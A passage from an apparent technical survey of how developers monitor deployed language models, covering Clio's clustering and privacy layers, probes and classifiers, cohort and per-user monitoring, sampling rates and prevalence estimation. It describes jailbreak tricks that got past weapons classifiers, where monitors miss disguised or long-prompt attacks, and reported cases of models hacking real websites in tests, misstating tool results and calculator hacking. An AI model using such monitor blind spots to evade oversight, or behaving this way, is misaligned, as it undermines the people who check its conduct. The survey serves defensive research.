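The estimated cost of naming the clusters looks too low. It allows 1,000 input tokens for each of 1,000 clusters, but the naming prompt contains 100 summaries, which would take 10,000 tokens at the assumed length. Correcting this raises the total to about $76, still less than a tenth of a cent per conversation. Conversation length affects the total much more. Reading the same number of agent transcripts, at 100,000 tokens each, would cost about $2,500 at the same prices.

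### Privacy layers and minimum cluster sizes

Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The model that summarises conversations has instructions to omit private information.
- Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
- The model that describes clusters has instructions to omit private information too.
- Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

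Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster removes clusters that meet the minimum number of conversations but describe only one person. For example, if Maria had 200 conversations about her loan, they could form such a cluster.

To test the privacy layers, Anthropic had a language model rate text on a scale from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (contains nothing identifying). About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Every cluster description scored 4 or 5. The sample was 5,000 conversations according to the paper's text, but 25,000 according to a table. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but these came from real cluster descriptions and versions edited to include fictional private details, so they may not cover every kind of leak.

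*CLIOPATRA* later showed that a local copy of Clio could leak medical details from synthetic conversations, so the layers reduce the risk but don't guarantee privacy. In 2026, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from cluster data that Anthropic planned to publish. They identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

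Higher minimum cluster sizes also hide more small groups. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. When Anthropic runs Clio to enforce its usage policies, it removes the minimum sizes and the final privacy check. In these runs, a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Published and internal safety analyses of the same traffic can therefore differ.

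### The facet determines what Clio can find

Because Clio clusters conversations by one facet at a time, the same conversations can form completely different groups. Here are Maria's conversation and two others, also invented:

| User | What the user asked for | What the assistant got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | A letter appealing a refused loan | Invented a regulation |
| Ben | A letter appealing a refused mortgage | Nothing notable |
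| Chloe | An essay on the French Revolution | Invented a quotation |

Clustering the conversations by what the user requested groups Maria's with Ben's and describes how people use the assistant. Researchers who want to find out why the assistant invented sources can instead cluster by the type of mistake it made. This groups Maria's conversation with Chloe's and describes the assistant's outputs, which gives the researchers a cohort in which to look for the cause.

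An analyst could also colour the request clusters by how often the assistant invented a source, which might show that this happens most in legal letters. But the analyst must first think to check for invented sources, whereas an open question about mistakes can reveal problems nobody had thought of.

Anthropic has used facets that describe its models as well as its users. For example, in a welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, it used Clio to find groups of conversations that elicit positive, neutral or negative affect from its models.

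Facets about behaviour are harder to get right than facets about topics. If the question is worded as though every conversation contains a mistake, the model will report one, and Ben's letter might end up in a cluster about "failing to ask for background" even though nothing is wrong with it. Anthropic therefore recommends including a "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering.

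Cluster names can also overstate harm. The prompts for naming clusters encourage specific descriptions of harm, and the prompts for the hierarchy slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. As a result, a correct answer without caveats may be placed under "overconfidence". Favouring such names is reasonable for a tool that looks for problems, but it makes a cluster's name poor evidence of how serious its typical conversation is.

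Clio's published accuracy figures come from facets about topics, and Anthropic warns against citing them for facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Anthropic also notes that Clio, like CohEx, produces different clusters when run twice on the same data.

### What developers have published

Most published studies of this kind describe how people use models. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that people used Claude.ai for more than 3,000 different work tasks, and that the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 sessions in which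 researchers used Claude.

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", and in August 2026 it published early results from three outside groups. Each wrote its own questions for about 250,000 conversations but received only the clusters and counts:

- A Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo.
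- An Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed.
- METR, which evaluates AI models, found that newer models seem to save programmers more time.

The Oxford study comes closest to explaining the model's behaviour across a population, but Claude judged both its own warmth and the users' mood. A friendly tone on one side might have influenced its judgement of the other, which could account for some of the correlation. METR also relied on Claude's judgement, to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. It found that Claude's estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers, which is evidence that the facet measures something real.

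The outside groups couldn't check their categories against the conversations. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could read the originals. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

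### Open versions and stricter privacy

According to *CLIOPATRA*, other AI providers have built similar platforms, but Clio is the only well-documented one that makes strong privacy claims. The basic design predates Clio. *Clio* cites a similar 2024 tool, LLooM, which finds high-level concepts in collections of text.

Several people have built open versions. *Kura* is a library for analysing a company's own chat data. In *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer*, Phylliida (2025) released a replication that runs on local models and used it on about 400,000 conversations with Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. These tools let researchers inspect the conversations behind a cluster if they have the right to read them.

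*Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) uses a similar process to find users' goals, but deliberately starts with too many clusters. After a language model describes each cluster, the method merges those with similar goals. It uses clustering partly because when a language model invents labels directly, the labels depend on the order of the data.

Researchers at Google replaced Clio's informal privacy layers with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, and let $M$ be the process that turns a dataset into a report. For every set $E$ of possible reports, the guarantee is

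$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, including Maria's conversation can make any particular report at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) achieves this by adding random noise to the clustering and to the counts. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. It then describes each cluster using only the most common keywords, without seeing the conversations. Liu and colleagues had to build a simplified version of Clio for comparison because Anthropic hadn't released its code.

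Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) remove the embeddings in *CALLIOPE*. They argue that turning a detailed summary into a vector, clustering the vectors and then describing the clusters in words loses information. In their method, a language model extracts keywords from every conversation, proposes topics based on the most common ones, and assigns each conversation to a topic or to none. It then repeats the process within each topic. To protect privacy, the method adds noise to the keyword counts and drops rare keywords.

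CALLIOPE matched known labels better than Urania did, and scored higher when a language model judged the clusters together with their names. The two performed similarly on measures that ignored the names. CALLIOPE's advantage was largest under strict privacy settings, where Urania tended to produce too few clusters or describe them poorly. But if the settings are so strict that no keywords survive, CALLIOPE's model generates topics from its general knowledge instead of the data, and the list may still look sensible.

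### Reading agents' transcripts

An agent's transcript may contain hundreds of actions, so a one-sentence summary of the user's request leaves out most of what happened. Tools for analysing agent transcripts therefore tend to focus on events within a run. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to help people search transcripts and ask questions about them.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent on 2,184 transcripts from 48 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. GPT-5 flagged behaviours such as checking or correcting earlier work. For 1,634 of the transcripts, the researchers compared how often agents succeeded when each behaviour was and wasn't flagged. This links behaviours to success but doesn't show that they caused it, since agents may check their work more often on some kinds of task than others.

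*Transect* (2026) describes a tool for running the same analysis repeatedly on a family of evaluations. The tool puts labels for the agent's activity, recorded events and token use on one timeline, and lets a reviewer open the original transcript from any point. These tools keep the evidence behind each pattern available, which Clio's published clusters do not.

### Independent checks of the clusters

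Cohen and colleagues propose two tests that don't require known categories. In the first, which tests the grouping, a judge sees several conversations from one cluster and one from another, and picks the odd one out. In the second, which also tests the description, the judge sees conversations from one cluster and chooses the cluster's description from a list. A cluster of loan appeals labelled "Help with writing" might pass the first test and fail the second.

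A version of the second test gave a much lower figure than Clio's 94%. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet described 64 clusters of text and then matched new texts to the descriptions. It chose the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. The descriptions were informative, but a reader who relied on them would often misplace a text. The 56% and 94% figures aren't directly comparable, because telling 64 clusters apart is harder than sorting clusters into 20 broad categories.

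Human reviewers were more favourable in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), where they found a model's names for clusters of social-media posts mostly meaningful and accurate. They saw up to ten posts per cluster, selected the same way as the posts the model had used to write its summary. This is a fair test of whether the model summarised its examples well, but a weaker test of whether the name fits the rest of the cluster.

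Researchers outside Anthropic cannot run these tests on Claude's traffic because they receive only the clusters. As a compromise, Anthropic could run the tests itself, using questions and pass marks that outsiders had set in advance.

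## Monitoring a deployed model by cohort and by single conversation

Suppose 300 accounts each ask a chat assistant for a letter from an employer confirming a salary of $52,000. People often need such letters, so a monitor that scores each conversation separately is unlikely to flag any of them. Taken together, 300 nearly identical requests look like loan fraud. But one user's request for instructions to make a nerve agent is easy to spot in a single conversation, while cohort monitoring could miss it if it is grouped with chemistry homework questions.

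Each approach therefore suits different harms. Which one scales better also depends on how much text a model has to read, how much is left for people to review, and how soon anyone can act.

### From a score to an alarm

Per-conversation monitors come in three main kinds. A classifier is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations. A language-model judge gets a written policy and a conversation, and answers whether the conversation breaks the policy. A probe, like the ones for toxicity described earlier, works on the deployed model's own activations. The simplest kind gives each token the score

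$$p=\sigma(w^{\top}a+b),$$

where $a$ is the token's activation, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Somebody then has to decide which scores should raise an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a monitor that estimates after each step how likely the output is to be safe. It raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold $\lambda$. A higher threshold catches more harm but causes more false alarms, so they choose the highest one that satisfies

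$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $n$ is the number of harmless conversations in a calibration set, $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of them that trigger an alarm, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With $n = 99$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, at most four of the conversations may trigger an alarm. The limit holds on average, and only if later traffic resembles the calibration set.

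A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a score that does a poor job of separating harmful text from harmless text. In one test, a detector trained for the task caught almost all harmful outputs, but in another, the general safety classifier Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations.

### What single-conversation monitors cost and catch

Running a second language model on every conversation is expensive, so much recent work tries to avoid it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four generations of Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a question across the functions of a computer program, or by telling the model to call chemicals "food flavorings". The second read each answer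 together with its prompt, which made such tricks harder but cost 50% more. The third used a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to check whatever the small one flagged. The fourth replaced the small classifier with a linear probe.

| System | Compute (oldest = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
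| Prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and the probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier. The saving in compute is large and well supported. Testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the last three systems, and their questions and rewards also changed during testing.

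Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the deployed model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a separate monitor needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

However, probes that need little compute can fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge. The table gives error rates for the judge, a simple probe that averages over all tokens, and their preferred probe, which uses the highest score from any window of ten tokens.

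| Type of input | Judge | Averaging probe | Preferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks inside very long prompts | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Missed attacks that build up over several turns | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |
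| Missed attacks that another model disguised | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a very long prompt because a short request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The preferred probe solved that problem even though its training data contained no long prompts, but it still missed many disguised attacks. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. The overall error also depends on Kramár and colleagues' choice to count a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

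Probes have since outperformed much larger judges on some tasks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe updates a small memory at every token, so its score can reflect earlier events in the session. They split agents' transcripts into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. They set every monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a calibration set. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3.

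That gap is partly due to an unequal test. The labels came from an elaborate language-model workflow, and the probe had trained on about a million of them, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The test also left out chunks the workflow couldn't decide on, which are presumably among the hardest. The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, and Kimi K3 in 0.03%, though Kimi K3 scored whole sessions there. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also reports an advantage for probes, but over older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

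Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% loss of output with 64 simultaneous users when the probe shared the model's processors, and a 0.6% loss when it had its own processor. These results make it hard to argue that a company can't afford to check every conversation. The stronger argument for monitoring by cohort is that some harm doesn't appear in any single conversation.

### Accounts that look suspicious only together

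*Clio* gives three cases in which a cluster led Anthropic to remove accounts:

- Many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to abuse the service.
- Many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play.
- Several accounts generated a large amount of traffic because their owners were reselling access to Claude.

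The first case is the clearest evidence for cohort monitoring, since even a perfect monitor of single conversations would have had nothing to flag. The second is weaker evidence because Anthropic's rules already prohibit sexually explicit content. But clustering revealed the coordination, which mattered because Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for one such violation. In the third case, the volume of traffic alone might have raised suspicion.

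*Clio* reports that simple text matching would have missed several of these attempts because their formats varied, but clustering by meaning still grouped them. The paper doesn't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent or how many networks Clio missed, so these cases show that the method can work but not how often it does.

Harm can also build up across one user's requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Anthropic also mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of getting past a monitor, the chance that at least one of 300 gets past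 is about 95%. The failed attempts are a strong warning sign, but a system can detect the pattern only if it keeps a record of them.

In August 2026, Anthropic defended its plan to keep 30 days of data from its most capable models as "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It expected the plan to be unpopular with customers and said it might hurt the business. A company would have little reason to take that risk if monitoring single requests already caught these attacks.

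### One summary for each user

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to look across conversations besides clustering, which Anthropic built when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. A request for Claude to click a button on a website could be part of testing the site or part of a click farm, which generates fake clicks on advertisements, and a single click looks the same in both cases.

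The method works in three stages:

1. A language model reduces each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world results, and details such as the language.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions.
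3. A member of staff reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

The random sample matters because the cited interactions are the ones the model chose to support its own conclusion.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries from the first stage with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred, and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries rated "Mostly" accurate or complete, which could have minor faults. Neither figure covers the second-stage reports, which contain the model's conclusions about a user. Sumers and colleagues call those reports highly reliable but give no figures. Checking the reports that look suspicious wouldn't show how many harmful users had been given reassuring reports by the model.

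Hierarchical summarisation examines individual users, a level between the cohort and the single conversation. It can recognise a click farm run from one account, which a per-conversation monitor may miss, and it can examine one user's behaviour in far more detail than a cluster name allows. But it normally keeps users separate, so each of the 300 accounts that asked for one salary letter would get its own unremarkable report. Anthropic therefore uses it alongside Clio, which looks for patterns across many users.

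### Harms that nobody listed in advance

A classifier is trained to detect particular harms, and a judge with a narrow policy checks only for what the policy describes. Clio groups conversations without a preset list of harms, so Anthropic has used it when it expected surprises. After releasing computer use in October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated a computer. Staff used the results to adjust safeguards and act against some accounts.

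In the months before the 2024 US elections, a model picked out conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio clustered them. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Removing it was useful enforcement, but it is weak evidence that clustering finds unforeseen harm, because Anthropic's policies already prohibited campaigning. Anthropic hasn't reported how many of these problems its other monitors would have missed.

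The best example of an unforeseen harm comes from hierarchical summarisation. Its instructions list possible harms but also tell the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. This open-ended instruction let the model flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't cover. A per-conversation judge could have the same instruction, so unexpected harms can also be found without clustering. Clustering is particularly useful for finding patterns across conversations that each look harmless, and problems that seem trivial once but matter when they happen 10,000 times.

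### Using clusters to check a classifier

Clio can also show where a per-conversation monitor goes wrong. Anthropic clustered a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Across clusters, the average rating had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the company's safety classifiers had flagged.

This figure shows that the two methods tended to flag conversations on similar topics, not that they flagged the same conversations. Suppose both methods flag 10 of the 100 conversations in one cluster and 50 of the 100 in another. Their rates would match exactly even if they flagged entirely different conversations within each cluster.

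The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. Clusters with many flags but low ratings pointed to false alarms:

- requests for help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because they contain so many personal details
- programming questions related to networks or security
- combat statistics for creatures in *Dungeons & Dragons*

Clusters with high ratings but few flags pointed to conversations the classifiers had missed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored, extremely sexual and violent novel, and 31% in one about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

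A random audit of the same size might contain only one or two conversations about monsters' hit points, which a reviewer could dismiss as isolated mistakes. Seeing them in a cluster lets the reviewer recognise a type of error that a developer can fix.

But the check treats Claude's ratings as correct. They had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations, half of which came from traffic that Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged. That sample contains more obvious cases than ordinary traffic, so a high correlation is easier to get. If Claude and the classifiers both overlook the same harm, its cluster looks safe on both measures. The check also depends on a judge to score each conversation, since Clio supplies only the groups.

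### Where the money and the hours go

Clio's published cost estimate is about $0.0005 per conversation, or $50 per 100,000, mostly for having a model read every conversation in the sample. A per-conversation judge with the same model, prices and prompt length, but a 10-token verdict instead of a 100-token summary, would cost less: $32.50 for input and $1.25 for output per 100,000 conversations. If a probe first selected 5.5% of those conversations, as in Cunningham and colleagues' system, the judge would cost under $2.

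| Method | Model cost per 100,000 conversations | What staff review | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | $0 | All 100,000 conversations | 5,000 hours |
| Judge that flags 5% | $33.75 | 5,000 conversations | 250 hours |
| Probe and judge that flag 0.05% | $1.86, plus the probe | 50 conversations | 2.5 hours |
| Clio | $48.81 | 1,000 cluster descriptions | 5.6 hours |

The staff times are based on three minutes per conversation and 20 seconds per cluster description. They exclude time spent investigating anything that looks suspicious.

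Clio therefore mainly saves human attention rather than computing, and a precise monitor leaves people with even less to read. But the monitor's 2.5 hours of reading cover only one kind of harm. Monitors for 20 kinds of harm would require 50 hours, while Clio's 1,000 cluster descriptions cover every topic common enough to form a cluster. A monitor also reaches a flag rate as low as 0.05% only if it rarely mistakes harmless conversations for harmful ones, which is difficult when real harm is rare.

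Clio can also save computing by running on only a sample of conversations. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, running Clio on all of them would cost about $4,900, and a 1% sample would cost about $49. But a network responsible for 2,000 conversations a day would contribute only about 20 to that sample, perhaps too few to form their own cluster. A monitor that blocks harmful answers has to check every answer, because it would let through any harmful ones it skipped.

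### Blocking an answer or removing a network

A probe can act before the user sees a harmful answer. In Alfano and colleagues' tests with 64 users, the median wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds when the probe ran on the same processors as the model. They also replayed successful attacks on Beam and estimated that stopping every conversation flagged by the end of the response would have cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so they couldn't adapt to it.

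Clio analyses past conversations, and a person has to interpret its clusters before anyone acts, so Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. Human review is sensible even when the clustering is accurate. If 3% of the conversations in a cluster don't belong there, as Anthropic's manual review found, banning every user in a cluster of 1,000 conversations could punish about 30 users for something they didn't do.

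The slower process can lead to a more lasting remedy. Removing a whole network forces its operator to start over, whereas a blocked attacker can just rephrase the request. Finding a cluster of false alarms can also help improve the classifier, which then acts on every later conversation.

### What developers disclose about combining the two

Anthropic's recent documents describe a similar division of labour. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of one model. According to their system card, Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. For its most capable models, Anthropic also requires safeguards that analyse stored usage over a period instead of one request at a time. A version of its Responsible Scaling Policy from August 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, commits Anthropic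 to updating the blocking classifiers with data from slower monitoring.

More detail is available about the monitoring of Anthropic's own use of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's 186-page document of that name, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic a language-model monitor reads:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
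| Reasoning from common agent software | 100% |
| Other reasoning that involves tools | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02% |

A second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read. Per-conversation monitoring can therefore also be a form of sampling. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic of which 0.2% was monitored. If the monitor picks requests independently at that rate, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one request from a 100-request agent run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later extension of this monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

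From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms. The setting that turned the classifiers off also stopped the logging of flags, and both failures went unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to the platforms. Anthropic later had a model review the stored transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

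A simple cohort statistic, the number of flags from each source, might have exposed this fault much sooner. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Cunningham and colleagues' system, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags. The rate for this traffic could have been quite different, but the counts would still have shown a large platform with no flags.

In the other failure, models in safety tests had internet access that Anthropic hadn't intended. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the number of runs at 141,006 and notes that three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic had the transcripts but hadn't examined them for this problem, and noticed it only during a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reasonably doubts the company's claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour.

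These disclosures give sampling rates and describe incidents, but they don't report how many harms each layer caught or how many only one layer could have caught. They also don't show how much clustering contributes now. The published case studies of Clio's use for safety date from 2024, and the monitoring across requests that Anthropic describes in 2026 could rely on per-user summaries or classifiers instead of clustering.

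### A trial that would compare them directly

No published study appears to have run both approaches on the same traffic and counted what each one found. Clio's check of the safety classifiers comes closest, but it used clusters to examine a classifier and did not compare how much harm each method would have found alone.

A fair trial would start with a month of stored conversations, to which an independent team secretly adds four kinds of harm:

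- single conversations that break a known rule
- single conversations with a kind of harm that no policy mentions
- sequences of requests from one account that are harmful only in combination
- networks of 10, 100 or 1,000 accounts whose conversations are all harmless individually

Each group of reviewers would then work from per-conversation flags, per-user summaries, clusters or all three, with the same hours and computing budget. The main results would be the share of planted harms each group finds, how long it takes, and how many innocent accounts it recommends for removal. A separate panel would judge any real harms the reviewers discover, without knowing which method found them. Some reviewers should get traffic with nothing planted in it, since people who expect to find a conspiracy may see one in any cluster.

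Which method wins overall would depend largely on the mixture of harms, so the results for each kind of harm should stay separate. The trial would also have to be fairly large, because if one method finds 60% of one kind of harm and another finds 40%, each group needs about 100 planted cases of that kind for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Only a developer could run the trial on its own private traffic, but outside researchers could plant the same harms in a public collection such as WildChat.

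## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs from a sample

In real traffic, unlike in a trial with planted harms, nobody knows how many conversations contain a given behaviour. A developer therefore has to estimate its prevalence, the share of conversations that show it, from a sample. The sample's size limits how rare a behaviour the developer can expect to find, and labelling mistakes often set a stricter limit.

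### What a random sample can show

If a behaviour has prevalence $p$, a random conversation lacks it with probability $1-p$, and $N$ random conversations all lack it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of finding at least one case is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. The last column below is for a service with 10 million conversations a day.

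| Prevalence | Chance of at least one case in a million | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 30 million | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million | 0.1 |

If a sample of $N$ conversations contains no cases, that is good evidence that the prevalence is below about $3/N$, because a higher prevalence would produce at least one case in over 95% of such samples. For a million conversations, the limit is about 3 in a million, so there could still be up to 30 cases a day on this service.

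Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes more data than detecting it. Ten cases in a sample give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18 cases, almost a fourfold range. Narrowing the interval to about 20% either side of the estimate takes about 100 cases.

These calculations hold for the month the sample came from, even if the cases are related to each other, but they may not hold for the next month. If a single operator produced every case, the prevalence could drop to zero when that operator leaves, or grow tenfold if the operator buys more accounts.

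### False alarms can outnumber real cases

A language model usually grades the sample. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A million conversations then contain 10 real cases and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if the grader catches every real case, only about 1% of its flags are correct, and the measured prevalence is about 100 times too high.

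Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If $\theta$ is the true prevalence, $r$ is the grader's recall (the share of real cases it catches) and $f$ is its false-alarm rate, the measured prevalence is

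$$\theta_{\text{measured}}=r\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

When $\theta$ and $f$ are both 0.1%, about half of the flags are wrong. For rare violations, false alarms distort the estimate much more than missed cases do, so Pinterest tunes its grader's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_{\text{measured}}-f}{r-f}.$$

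*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model judges and estimates $r$ and $f$ from examples with known labels.

The correction doesn't make the estimate in the example above reliable. Even if the developer knew $f$ exactly, the number of false alarms in a million conversations would typically vary by about 32 from one sample to the next, three times the number of real cases. In practice, the developer also has to estimate $f$, and an estimate from 10,000 harmless conversations would typically be off by about 0.03 percentage points, around 30 times the prevalence itself.

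Checking the flags works better. At three minutes each, a person could read all 1,010 flagged conversations in about 50 hours and count the real cases directly. Another grader could do some of this work, but only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first grader's.

Checking the cases a grader flagged doesn't reveal the ones it missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions for customers, a language-model grader caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The study points out that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels, because the grader may be unable to detect the behaviour. If human labels show that the grader catches 20% of cases, a million conversations without a flag suggest a prevalence below 15 in a million. With a perfect grader, the limit would be 3 in a million.

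### Simulating a deployment before release

A random sample of traffic describes a model that people already use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI estimates the same rates for a model it hasn't released:

1. Choose random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
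2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, fix it, and measure how often the grader flags the new replies. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) says the company has started using this method in its safety reviews.

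The study covers four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All the conversations come from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excludes business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not hold for those.

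The graders tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and nine concerned misalignment or awareness of being tested, such as lying about the results of a tool. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
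| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first two rows, the method forecast that false statements about tools would triple and needless requests for confirmation would halve, and both forecasts were close.

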